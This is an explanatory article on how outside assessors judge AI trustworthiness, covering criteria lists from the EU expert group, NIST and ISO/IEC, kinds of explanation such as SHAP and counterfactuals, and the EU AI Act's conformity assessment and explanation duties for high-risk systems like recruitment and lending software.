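# How regulators assess the trustworthiness of AI systems, and what part explanation plays

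## What outside assessors judge, and what counts as an explanation

In most countries, someone other than the manufacturer inspects risky products such as aircraft and medicines, and governments have begun to do the same for AI systems that make or shape important decisions. A *trustworthiness assessment* is a judgement, against stated criteria, of whether people should rely on a system for a given use. An *outside assessor* is any body that makes such a judgement about a system it did not build, such as a regulator, a bank supervisor, a certification company or a government testing institute. Assessors disagree about how much they need to know about how a system works. Some mainly test its outputs, while others want an *explanation*, which means information about how the system works or why it produced a particular output, in a form a person can use.

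Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate each loan applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and repayment history, and refuses anyone above some cut-off. The developers trained the model on several years of past loans and have figures showing that it predicts better than the scorecard it replaces. An outside assessor has to decide whether the bank may rely on it. She would want to know whether the predictions are accurate for this year's applicants and would remain so in a recession. She would also ask whether the bank would refuse some groups more than others by using the model and on what grounds, whether a loan officer could recognise a bad score and overrule it, what a refused applicant will be told, and who is accountable for mistakes.

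An outside assessor can judge part of a lending model's trustworthiness by using its scores and repayment records to work out how often it was wrong, and for whom. These records are incomplete, since nobody finds out whether the refused applicants would have repaid. The assessor also needs some account of the model itself to learn why it refuses so many people from one district, and whether the reason will still make sense next year.

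### Trust, trustworthiness and evidence

Trust is an attitude that people hold towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. The two can easily differ. Customers may trust a bad scoring model because the bank's app looks professional, or distrust a good one because it refused a neighbour. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of papers from two AI ethics conferences, notes that academic writers use "trustworthiness" both for an objective attribute and for somebody's perception of it. An outside assessor judges the attribute. The perception matters too, but people can base their trust on sound expectations only if someone has assessed the system accurately, so an assessment that raises public confidence in a poor model has failed.

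A *criterion* is a property that the assessor judges, such as accuracy or fairness, and evidence is whatever shows that the system has that property. *Trustworthiness* (2022), a general information technology vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". A note adds that verifiability includes measurability and demonstration by objective evidence. By this definition, an excellent scoring model is not trustworthy if nobody can check that it is excellent, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Trustworthiness also depends on whose expectations are considered, since a bank's shareholders and its loan applicants expect different things of a loan model.

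Much confusion about explanation arises because it can be either a criterion or evidence that a system meets some other criterion. If the law entitles a refused applicant to reasons, giving them is a criterion, and even an accurate model fails if it cannot supply them. When a reviewer reads the model's rules to check whether postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, the criterion is fairness and the explanation is evidence.

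### The published lists of criteria

Discussions of trustworthy AI often refer to a few lists. The oldest of the main ones is in *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission. The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and turn this into seven requirements. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) reproduce them in *Can AI be Auditable?* The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and standards, published seven characteristics in January 2023 in *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework. The ISO/IEC vocabulary gives fifteen characteristics as examples. The table matches the lists roughly by subject.

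| Subject | Expert Group, 2019 | NIST, 2023 | ISO/IEC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as intended | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, quality, safety |
| Withstanding attack and failure | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Security, resilience, integrity, availability, authenticity |
| Openness | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
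| Answerability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Human control | Human agency and oversight | No separate heading | Controllability, usability |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy |
| Fair treatment | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Not in the list |
| Wider effects | Societal and environmental well-being | No separate heading | Not in the list |

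Only NIST gives explainability its own heading. The Expert Group includes it under transparency and, in the passage that Verma and colleagues quote, asks for explanations of a system and its decisions to suit whoever receives them. That requirement is based on an ethical principle the group calls explicability, which the passage reproduced in PANELFIT's *Transparency* applies to the data and the business model as well as to the system. The ISO/IEC vocabulary includes transparency but not explainability, probably because it was written for information technology in general, where engineers can usually read the program. A companion standard written for AI has a clause on explainability under trustworthiness, alongside others on robustness, reliability, resilience, controllability, predictability, transparency, and bias and fairness, according to the contents page of the edition that the Slovenian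 standards institute issued as *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2026).

None of these lists includes a method for combining its entries. NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics, and describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. It also acknowledges that the characteristics can conflict. An organisation may have to choose between predictive accuracy and interpretability, or between interpretability and privacy, and NIST says analysis can reveal such a trade-off without showing how to resolve it. Two competent assessors could therefore apply the same seven characteristics to the same loan model and disagree about whether it is trustworthy.

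The Expert Group's requirements have not changed since publication. The guidelines came with a checklist, mainly for developers and deployers, which the group planned to review in early 2020 after a trial, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The guidelines' larger influence has been on the EU AI Act, for which they laid the groundwork, according to Verma and colleagues.

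According to a notice in the online edition of *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), NIST is working on a new version, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Of the seven characteristics on NIST's list, fairness seems the most likely to be affected by that instruction, which does not mention explainability.

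The British standards catalogue lists ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness. Vocabulary* (2022) as current but under review. ISO/IEC's AI terminology standard received a correction in December 2025, and two amendments are in progress. SIST (2025), the Slovenian standards institute, held a public enquiry on the first, which deals with generative AI. Work on the second began in October 2025, according to the project page for *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* from DIN, the German standards body.

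Assessors also write different lists for their own staff. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. OCC (2026) gives its examiners sixteen components grouped under purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Most of these concern how the bank manages a system, including who may change it, who monitors it and how the bank recovers when it fails. No component has explainability in its title, though one covers documentation and auditability and another covers reporting and transparency. The framework covers credit decisions, but the OCC aims it at generative systems and agents that act on their own. Other models, which would include most loan scorers, fall under the OCC's general principles on model risk. Following a 2026 executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the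 term includes quite ordinary software.

### Explainability and interpretability

The two central terms, *explainability* and *interpretability*, have no settled meaning. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) proposes definitions for financial regulators. The paper was published by the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the Bank for International Settlements that works with financial supervisors. It defines explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a human, and interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings. For a loan application, explainability concerns why the model recommended accepting it, while interpretability concerns how the model reached that recommendation. Under these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but some explainable models are not interpretable.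 For example, an analyst may be able to describe the behaviour of a large neural network and give reasons for its outputs without being able to trace the computation.

NIST reverses the two definitions. In its framework, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how"), and interpretability concerns the meaning of the output for the person using it (the "why"). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the clash in a footnote. A vendor who promises a bank an "explainable" loan model has promised reasons for individual scores under one definition and an account of the model's mechanisms under the other, so the vendor could deliver one while the bank expects the other. The Institute's definitions are the ones to keep in mind unless a regulator defines the words differently.

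Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several definitions from other bodies, which differ over whom the explanation is for. US banking agencies have defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is a matter for technical staff. The OECD focuses on the people affected, who should get easy-to-understand information about how the system reached its result. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, asks how far someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms.

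Explainability also comes in degrees. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect supervisors to conclude "yes, to a certain extent" more often than a plain yes or no, and how much is enough will depend on the use and the assessor. That seems right, and it means a rule requiring "explainability" without further detail leaves most of the decision to whoever applies it.

### The kinds of explanation

The simplest kind of explanation is documentation of the design. For the loan model, this would record which past loans the developers trained on, what they counted as a default, which inputs they considered and dropped, and where the model performs badly. Bank guidelines on model risk commonly call for documentation of a model's theory, assumptions, logic and limitations. Such documentation describes the system as a whole, so it doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. Verma and colleagues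 report that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, and that the requirements are vague outside the heavily regulated sectors.

Some models are simple enough to read. A decision tree is a series of if-then rules: if debts exceed 40% of income and the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse. A generalised additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

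score = baseline + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(repayment history)

A reviewer can plot f₂ and see exactly how another thousand pounds of debt changes the score. With such models, the explanation is the model itself, so the two cannot differ. But these models quickly become harder to follow as they grow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules or nodes, so a tree with thousands of branches is too large to understand in practice, even though it is readable in principle.

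When nobody can interpret a model directly, analysts use a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. The most common type is *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a share of the output. Suppose the average applicant has a predicted default risk of 6% and one applicant scores 15%. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing up a joint result. It might assign five of the nine extra percentage points to her debts, three to a missed payment and one to a short employment record. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alters her details slightly many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The simple model's weights show which inputs matter for cases like hers. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, UK financial firms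 reported using feature importance measures and SHAP most.

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, without giving the weights. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reproduce an example in which a lender refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 and tells him that he would have got it if he earned £45,000. An ordinary customer can understand this immediately and perhaps act on it, but learns very little about the rest of the model.

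Language models add a kind of explanation that older guidance on model risk did not anticipate. They can write out their reasoning before they answer, or justify the answer afterwards, in ordinary prose. A loan officer would find this the easiest kind of explanation to read. But the model generates this prose word by word, as it does all its output, and nothing in that process guarantees that the prose describes the computation behind the decision. Because these models usually choose each word partly at random, the same loan application may also get a different explanation on a second run.

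That worry concerns *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed. Post-hoc methods can produce unfaithful explanations too. Explanations can be *global*, describing the model's overall behaviour, or *local*, accounting for a single output. Developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while the applicant wants to know about her own case. SHAP can provide both, since an analyst can compute the shares for one applicant or average their sizes over fifty thousand.

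### What an explanation is for

An explanation can serve four purposes in an assessment, and people arguing about "explainable AI" often have different purposes in mind.

Explanation can determine whether anyone reviews a system at all. US law excludes some software that advises doctors from medical-device regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. For banks, explanation affects only how much review a model gets. The Prudential Regulation Authority treats lack of explainability as one of the factors that make a model complex. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and a higher rating brings more frequent and intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that explainability matters most for the models that lack it. The extra scrutiny makes more sense as an incentive, since it gives a bank a reason to prefer the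 more explainable of two models that perform about equally well.

Elsewhere, explanation is a requirement in itself. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a model bought from a third party is not fit for purpose if the bank does not fully understand it. Under such a rule, a bank cannot justify using a model it does not understand by showing that the model is accurate. The argument for the rule is that institutions should not make decisions they cannot account for, but it may force a lender to use a less accurate model, to the detriment of applicants who would have repaid.

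The third job of an explanation is to serve as evidence for some other criterion. NIST observes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. Bank supervisors took this view as early as 2001. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, was then preparing to let banks use their own internal ratings of credit risk, and it warned that a black box that the bank's own staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the ratings. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, has examined explainability more closely where a firm must justify decisions to clients, auditors or the supervisor. It asks what drives the results and how the application behaves under different conditions, so that it can judge whether the results are plausible and robust. Faithfulness matters most for this job, because an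 unfaithful explanation could lead a reviewer to clear a model that discriminates.

Lastly, an explanation can protect people once the system is in use. US guidance from 2011 expected the business staff who use a bank's model to be able to question its assumptions when the outputs do not seem to make sense, which is hard to do if they see only a number. Singapore's principles for AI in finance ask firms to give customers a way to inquire about a decision, appeal against it and request a review, but an appeal is of little use to a customer who does not know what went wrong.

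An explanation that serves one purpose well may not serve another. The £45,000 counterfactual may be ideal for the refused applicant but useless to a supervisor who wants to know whether the model will remain reliable in a recession. A four-hundred-page design file may help the supervisor but is useless to the applicant.

### What an assessor can learn from outputs alone

An outside body can partly assess an AI system without any explanation of how it works. Verma and colleagues define *auditability* as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. Their example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Without access to the formula, the news organisation ProPublica compared the tool's scores with what defendants went on to do, and reported bias against Black defendants.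 The developer disputed the finding using a different measure of fairness. The tool's outputs were enough to establish the pattern of errors, but not to settle which pattern counts as unfair.

| Criterion | Are outputs enough? | What explanatory information adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Largely, if the assessor knows the true outcomes | Whether the accuracy rests on a pattern likely to last |
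| Robustness | For the conditions the assessor tests | Which untested conditions could break the system |
| Fairness | For gaps between groups | What causes a gap, and whether a legitimate reason accounts for it |
| Security | For the attacks the assessor tries | Weak points in the design that nobody has attacked yet |
| Human oversight | In part, through trials with real users | Whether users know enough to question an output |
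| Accountability | No | Records of who built, approved and changed the system |
| Soundness of the method | No | The theory and assumptions behind the model |
| Explainability | No | The explanation itself, which the assessor must examine |

The upper rows rely on tests, which cover only the cases that someone thought to include. NIST therefore asks developers to pair accuracy figures with realistic test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. To judge how a system will behave outside those conditions, an assessor has to reason from how it works or wait and see what it does.

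Testing a system's outputs also requires knowing the right answers. A lender must wait to see whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have. With generative AI, there may be no right answer. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, Singapore's central bank has noted that banks struggle to find ground truth for some of the newer uses, and that established methods for explaining the outputs are generally lacking too.

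## The EU AI Act's check on high-risk systems

The European Union adopted the EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, in 2024. Its most detailed duties concern *high-risk* systems, meaning those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Before a company sells such a system in the EU, the system must go through a *conformity assessment*, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the company that built the system carries out this assessment itself. Public authorities can examine the system later and have considerable powers when they do.

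Software that ranks job applicants is a typical high-risk system. Suppose a company trains a model on the CVs and later careers of past hires, and sells it to an employer that receives four hundred applications for one job. The model scores each applicant, and a recruiter reads the applications from the highest score down until she has enough people to interview. The Act calls the software company the *provider* and the employer the *deployer*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows the duties of both as they have stood since July 2026.

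None of these duties applies to the software company yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for recruitment software and the other uses in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties begin on 2 August 2028. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all late.

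The amended Act also exempts systems that are already on the market on the start date, until their design changes significantly. If the provider has lawfully sold one copy by then, it can keep selling the same type and model. A company that releases its ranking software in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Few software companies go that long without changing a design, but the amendment does not settle whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

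### Deciding whether the software is high-risk

The employment entry in Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that filter applications and evaluate candidates, so it plainly covers software that ranks applicants. A provider can still avoid the high-risk label by showing that its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment. A tool that converts CVs into a common format would probably qualify. But this exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means evaluating their personal characteristics automatically, and ranking applicants seems to require such profiling.

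The provider makes this classification itself. If it decides that its system is not high-risk, it must record its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and give the reasoning to any national authority that asks. An authority that disagrees can require the provider to comply, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the requirements. Since the 2026 amendment, providers must still name the condition they rely on in the database, but they no longer have to summarise their grounds. An outsider who suspects a misclassification therefore has less information to judge it by.

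### What the assessor has to find

Articles 9 to 15 set out the requirements. Whoever assesses the ranking software, inside or outside the company, has to find evidence on each one.

Article 9 requires a *risk management system* that operates throughout the product's life. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. It removes what risk it can through design, then judges whether the rest is acceptable. For software that ranks job applicants, the obvious risk is discrimination, and an obvious misuse is an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their applications. The Act does not set thresholds for testing, but the assessor should find that the provider chose its own, along with its metrics, before it ran the tests.

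Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The assessor needs to know where the data came from, what the provider assumed they measure, and how it looked for bias and gaps. The assumptions can matter more than errors in the data. If the provider trained the model to predict who would be promoted, for example, it assumed that past promotions reflected merit. The data must also suit the place and setting in which employers will use the software, so records from Parisian banks may be a poor basis for ranking warehouse staff in Gdańsk.

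Checking for ethnic bias usually requires knowing people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. A new Article 4a, which replaces a paragraph of Article 10, lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be sufficient, under conditions that include strict access controls and later deletion. The article also extends this permission to deployers, so the employer may run its own check, though the article does not require it to.

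Article 11 requires *technical documentation*, in which the provider records the system's design, data, tests and limits. It must be clear and complete enough for an authority to judge compliance, though smaller companies may use a simplified form. Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic logs so that its behaviour can be reconstructed later. Providers and organisations using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise.

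Article 13 covers what the employer learns about the software. The assessor checks the instructions for use, which must include the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, the performance for particular groups. Article 14 covers *human oversight*, the arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop a system. The assessor checks whether the recruiter can disregard a ranking or halt the system, and whether the design helps the recruiter stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a recruiter who reads only the first thirty names on a ranked list is unlikely to notice that the software has misjudged someone much further down.

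Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must declare the software's accuracy figures in the instructions. As in lending, those figures will be incomplete, because nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The assessor also looks for protection against manipulation, such as an applicant hiding text in her CV to raise her score. If the software keeps learning after release, the provider must guard against feedback loops. One could easily develop here, because employers mostly hire people the software ranks highly, and the software then trains on data about those people's careers.

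### Who carries out the assessment

Under Article 43, the provider of recruitment software assesses the software itself, using a procedure called *internal control*, which is set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements and examines its technical documentation to judge whether the software complies with Articles 9 to 15. It also checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the product after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility, adds the CE mark, and registers the software in the EU database.

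Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the software goes on sale. The same is true of every other Annex III use except biometrics, including exam monitoring, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and tools for the police, border authorities and courts. So for most Annex III systems, the Act's conformity assessment consists of the developer's own verification and a signed legal declaration.

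Biometric systems, including those that identify people remotely, categorise them by their biometric data, or recognise their emotions, can face an outside check. A provider that has fully applied the relevant EU standards may choose internal control. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. If the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority acts as the notified body.

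Annex VII gives the notified body access to information in stages. The body starts with the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, remotely if necessary. It may require more evidence or further tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests are unsatisfactory. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only after exhausting all other reasonable means, and must give reasons. The body therefore relies first on the provider's written account and then on tests, and may never examine the model itself.

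If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for Annex III systems. The body then audits the provider periodically, may visit the premises where the provider develops and tests its systems, and assesses any change that could affect compliance. If a system fails because of its training data, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

An employer's ranking software gets less scrutiny than a face recognition system. One reason, found in the Act itself, is the limited capacity of notified bodies. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may extend notified-body assessment to the other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough staff. Internal control also leaves legal responsibility clearly with the provider, which faces fines if its declaration is wrong. The weakness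 of internal control is that discrimination in recruitment is hard to see from outside, because a rejected applicant knows only her own result. A pattern across thousands of applicants may stay hidden until someone with access to the records looks for it.

### Medical devices and machinery

A different test applies to AI in regulated products. It is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and the law on that product requires an outside assessment for health or safety reasons. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that serve only convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone.

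A notified body may already have to examine software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, under the EU's rules on medical devices. From August 2028, that assessment will also cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, and the body will have the access to data, tests and models that Annex VII provides. The amendment also requires the body to check the provider's quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body's assessment if it follows the relevant standards. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it also follows standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements.

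The Commission may limit the AI Act's duties for such products where they overlap with product law that already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

The European Union has moved machinery out of this arrangement and into a group of products, including aircraft, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An assessor of an industrial robot will then work from one law rather than the two that would otherwise have applied. How much protection changes will depend on how the Commission drafts the requirements.

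### Standards and notified bodies

The Act relies on *harmonised standards* to give specific meaning to words like "appropriate" and "sufficiently". European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes a reference to them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

The standards are behind schedule. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) described those on risk management and quality management as unfinished. In July 2026 the European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. If standards are not produced or prove inadequate, the Commission can adopt *common specifications* instead.

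The lack of a standard leads to more outside scrutiny in some sectors and more discretion for the provider in others. A provider of biometric systems with no standard or common specification to follow must go to a notified body, and a medical device manufacturer may lose the option of assessing itself. A provider of ranking software assesses itself whether or not a standard exists, but without one it has to decide what "sufficiently representative" means.

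Notified bodies are also at an early stage. According to the European Union, member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities and the national arrangements for conformity assessment. The amendment is meant to speed this up by letting organisations apply once to assess a product under both its own law and the AI Act, where the product law provides for a single application. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices may check the AI requirements too, but they have to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new annex lists the kinds of system for which a body can seek designation, from expert systems to AI agents. It has codes for only one of the Annex III uses, biometrics, because notified bodies will not assess the others.

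### Where the Act calls for explanation

No article in the Act has explainability as its title. Duties to explain appear in four places, each with a different recipient.

| Provision | Who receives the explanation | What it must convey | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The employer | Enough about the software's operation to interpret its output and use it properly | Software company |
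| Article 14 | The recruiter who oversees the software | Its capacities and limits, and how to interpret its output correctly | Software company, through the design |
| Annex IV | The authority or notified body | The system's general logic, main design choices and aims | Software company |
| Article 86 | The rejected applicant | The software's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | Employer |

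Annex IV is the most technical part, and it calls for a global explanation of the system. In the text reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the documentation must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices, what the provider designed the system to optimise, and the relevance of the different parameters. The provider must also record any trade-off it made in meeting the Act's requirements. For example, if it gave up some transparency for accuracy by choosing a neural network over a simpler model that recruiters could have understood, the file should include that choice. The documentation must also assess which technical measures would help employers to interpret the output.

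Article 86 gives a job applicant the right to a local explanation, meaning one about the decision in her own case. She can demand a "clear and meaningful" explanation from an employer who bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give her this right, and data protection law gives her a partly overlapping one.

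How much the employer must disclose about the model is less clear. The employer might tell the applicant that the software ranked her 214th of 400, that the recruiter read only the first thirty applications, and that the job required a licence she did not have. That may be enough if the missing licence explains the rejection. If the ranking alone decided the outcome, the main elements of the decision would seem to include whatever produced the ranking. But the employer can only pass on what the software supplies, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the software's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable". An employer could therefore owe an explanation that the software was not built to provide.

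The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 86, which grants the right to an explanation, is in a later chapter, so on a literal reading the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But an applicant would struggle to use it before December 2027, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until then, and the Act exempts most systems already on the market.

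### Whether the Act requires explainable models

The provisions on explanation can be read in two ways. The stricter reading requires a provider to be able to explain individual outputs, so using a model that nobody can explain to rank applicants would be unlawful. The looser reading requires only that the provider give people enough information to use the system properly, and that information might not explain why the model produced a given score.

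The stricter reading starts from Article 13, which governs design. The provider must build the system so that its operation is sufficiently transparent, and a good manual cannot make up for an opaque product. Article 14 then requires that overseers can interpret the output correctly. A recruiter who sees only a numerical score would probably struggle to do this, or to know when to overrule the software. Article 86 also entitles the person affected to an explanation of the main elements of the decision. Buscemi and colleagues lean towards this reading. They treat model explainability as part of Article 13 and say the article enables users, regulators and auditors to understand a system's decision-making logic.

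The looser reading relies on qualifications in the Act's wording. Transparency has to be *sufficient*, and its type and degree depend on what the provider and deployer need to meet their own obligations. The instructions must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", a phrase that would be pointless if every high-risk system had to have that ability. Overseers must be able to interpret the output as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", given the available interpretation tools, so the duty seems to depend on the state of the technology. The Act also does not prohibit any type of model for being opaque.

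Much of the disagreement is about what "interpret" means. In one sense, a recruiter can interpret an applicant's score of 80 if she knows that it predicts a place in the top fifth, that the prediction is often wrong, and that the model performs badly for people returning from parental leave. In another sense, she can interpret it if she knows why this applicant got 80. Neither sense requires her to follow the model's computation, so the Act's "interpret" is closer to what the Financial Stability Institute calls explainability than to what it calls interpretability.

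The looser reading fits the text better, mainly because of "where applicable". Even on this reading, the amount of transparency required depends on the purpose, which here is to let a recruiter make a fair decision about a particular person. A system that shuts a valve when the pressure rises may need only a reliable alarm and a stop button. The recruiter will usually need at least some reasons for a score, and a provider that offers none would have to show that she can oversee the software properly without them. Courts have not decided the point because the duties have not yet begun.

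### What authorities can demand later

National *market surveillance authorities* check products that are already on sale, and they are the first outside assessors with power over ranking software. Anyone who believes that a provider or employer has broken the Act can complain to one. If an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers people's safety or rights, it must evaluate the system against all the Act's requirements. It can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the software, usually within fifteen working days at most. It can also demand changes to a system that complies with every article if it finds that the system still presents a risk.

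Under Article 74, providers must give the authority full access to whatever technical documentation and training, validation and test data it needs for its work. The authority can also ask for the logs. It can get the source code only if it shows that it needs the code to assess compliance and that tests and checks based on the data and documentation were not enough.

Source code may be of limited use for this purpose. For a model that learned from data, the code mostly describes how the provider trained and ran it, while the reasons for a particular ranking lie in the parameters. Annex VII expressly allows a notified body to access the parameters as a last resort, but Article 74 does not mention them. An authority might still obtain them through its general powers under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, since Article 74 preserves those powers. It could also learn a good deal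 without the parameters by running thousands of invented CVs through the software and changing one detail at a time.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law, can also obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documentation does not show whether discrimination has occurred, they can ask the authority to organise technical tests of the system. Although this arrangement depends on someone first suspecting a problem, it is probably the Act's best answer to the weakness of self-assessment in recruitment, because it combines a body that knows discrimination law with one that can access the software.

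The AI Office, a part of the Commission, will supervise some ranking tools instead of a national authority. The amendment gave it sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for areas such as finance and policing. It also has sole charge of systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. The AI Office would therefore supervise a recruitment tool that a large AI developer builds on its own language model, while a national authority would supervise a similar tool that a small company builds on the same model. Where the AI Office is in charge, it supervises the provider, and a separate employer that uses the tool remains under national supervision.

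The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority and some additional ones listed in the amendment. It can go beyond the explanation in the file by ordering a company to provide access to its system and explanations of it. During an inspection, its officials can also question staff and record their answers. A company that refuses to submit to an investigation faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day.

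### Turning the requirements into checks

A provider assessing its ranking software needs a list of things to check, but the Act does not contain one. Buscemi and colleagues, who work at public research institutes in Luxembourg and Sweden, have written one. They group the Act's obligations under the High-Level Expert Group's seven requirements and add quality management, risk management, technical documentation and record-keeping. They divide these eleven requirements into 48 smaller ones and attach 66 checks taken from international standards, an auditors' manual, data protection law and research papers.

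Each check is either a *control*, which concerns procedures, documents and safeguards, or a *test*, which measures how the system behaves. For example, confirming that a person can take over from the system is a control, and attacking it to find its weaknesses is a test. The published tables contain 53 controls and 13 tests. This balance reflects how much of the Act is about processes and records, but it also means a provider could complete four-fifths of the list without measuring anything about the rankings.

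| Article | Standard in the Act | Examples of checks from Buscemi and colleagues | What the assessor must still decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | "Acceptable" remaining risk | Structured search for risks; monitoring plan | How many wrongful rejections are acceptable |
| 10 | "Sufficiently representative" data | Search for gaps in representation; balanced sampling | Which groups to compare, and how large a gap matters |
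| 11 | "Clear and comprehensive" documentation | Table linking each obligation to its evidence | How much detail is enough |
| 12 | Traceability suited to the purpose | Tamper-evident logs | Which events to record |
| 13 | "Sufficiently transparent" operation | Explanations of single outputs; plain language | Whether the explanations are true and useful |
| 14 | "Effectively" overseen | Manual override; supervision by staff | Whether recruiters would ever overrule a ranking |
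| 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy and robustness | Stress tests; attack tests; checks on confidence scores | How accurate the software must be |

The last column is long because the checks have no pass marks. One check is to verify that the provider applied fairness metrics across protected groups, but the list does not specify which metrics to use or how large a difference would count as failure. As with COMPAS, whether a system is judged fair can depend on the metric chosen. Buscemi and colleagues present the list as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and expect others to break the obligations down differently for other sectors and risks. Two assessors who use the list will at least examine the same things, so it will be easier to see where they disagree.

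Some checks also go further than the articles they are meant to support. The list includes an independent ethics committee and a way for users to switch off AI functions, neither of which Articles 9 to 15 require. A provider could fail such a check and still comply with the Act.

The researchers tried the list on a system that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on its vehicles' internal networks. The system combines machine learning with logical rules that engineers can read, and sends low-confidence detections to a person. Some entries in the case study describe finished work, such as tests with artificial attacks, while others read as instructions, such as monitoring for changes in network traffic after software updates. The study shows that engineers can apply the list to a real product. It does not report detection rates or conclude that the system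 would pass, so it does not establish whether using the list would separate good products from bad ones.

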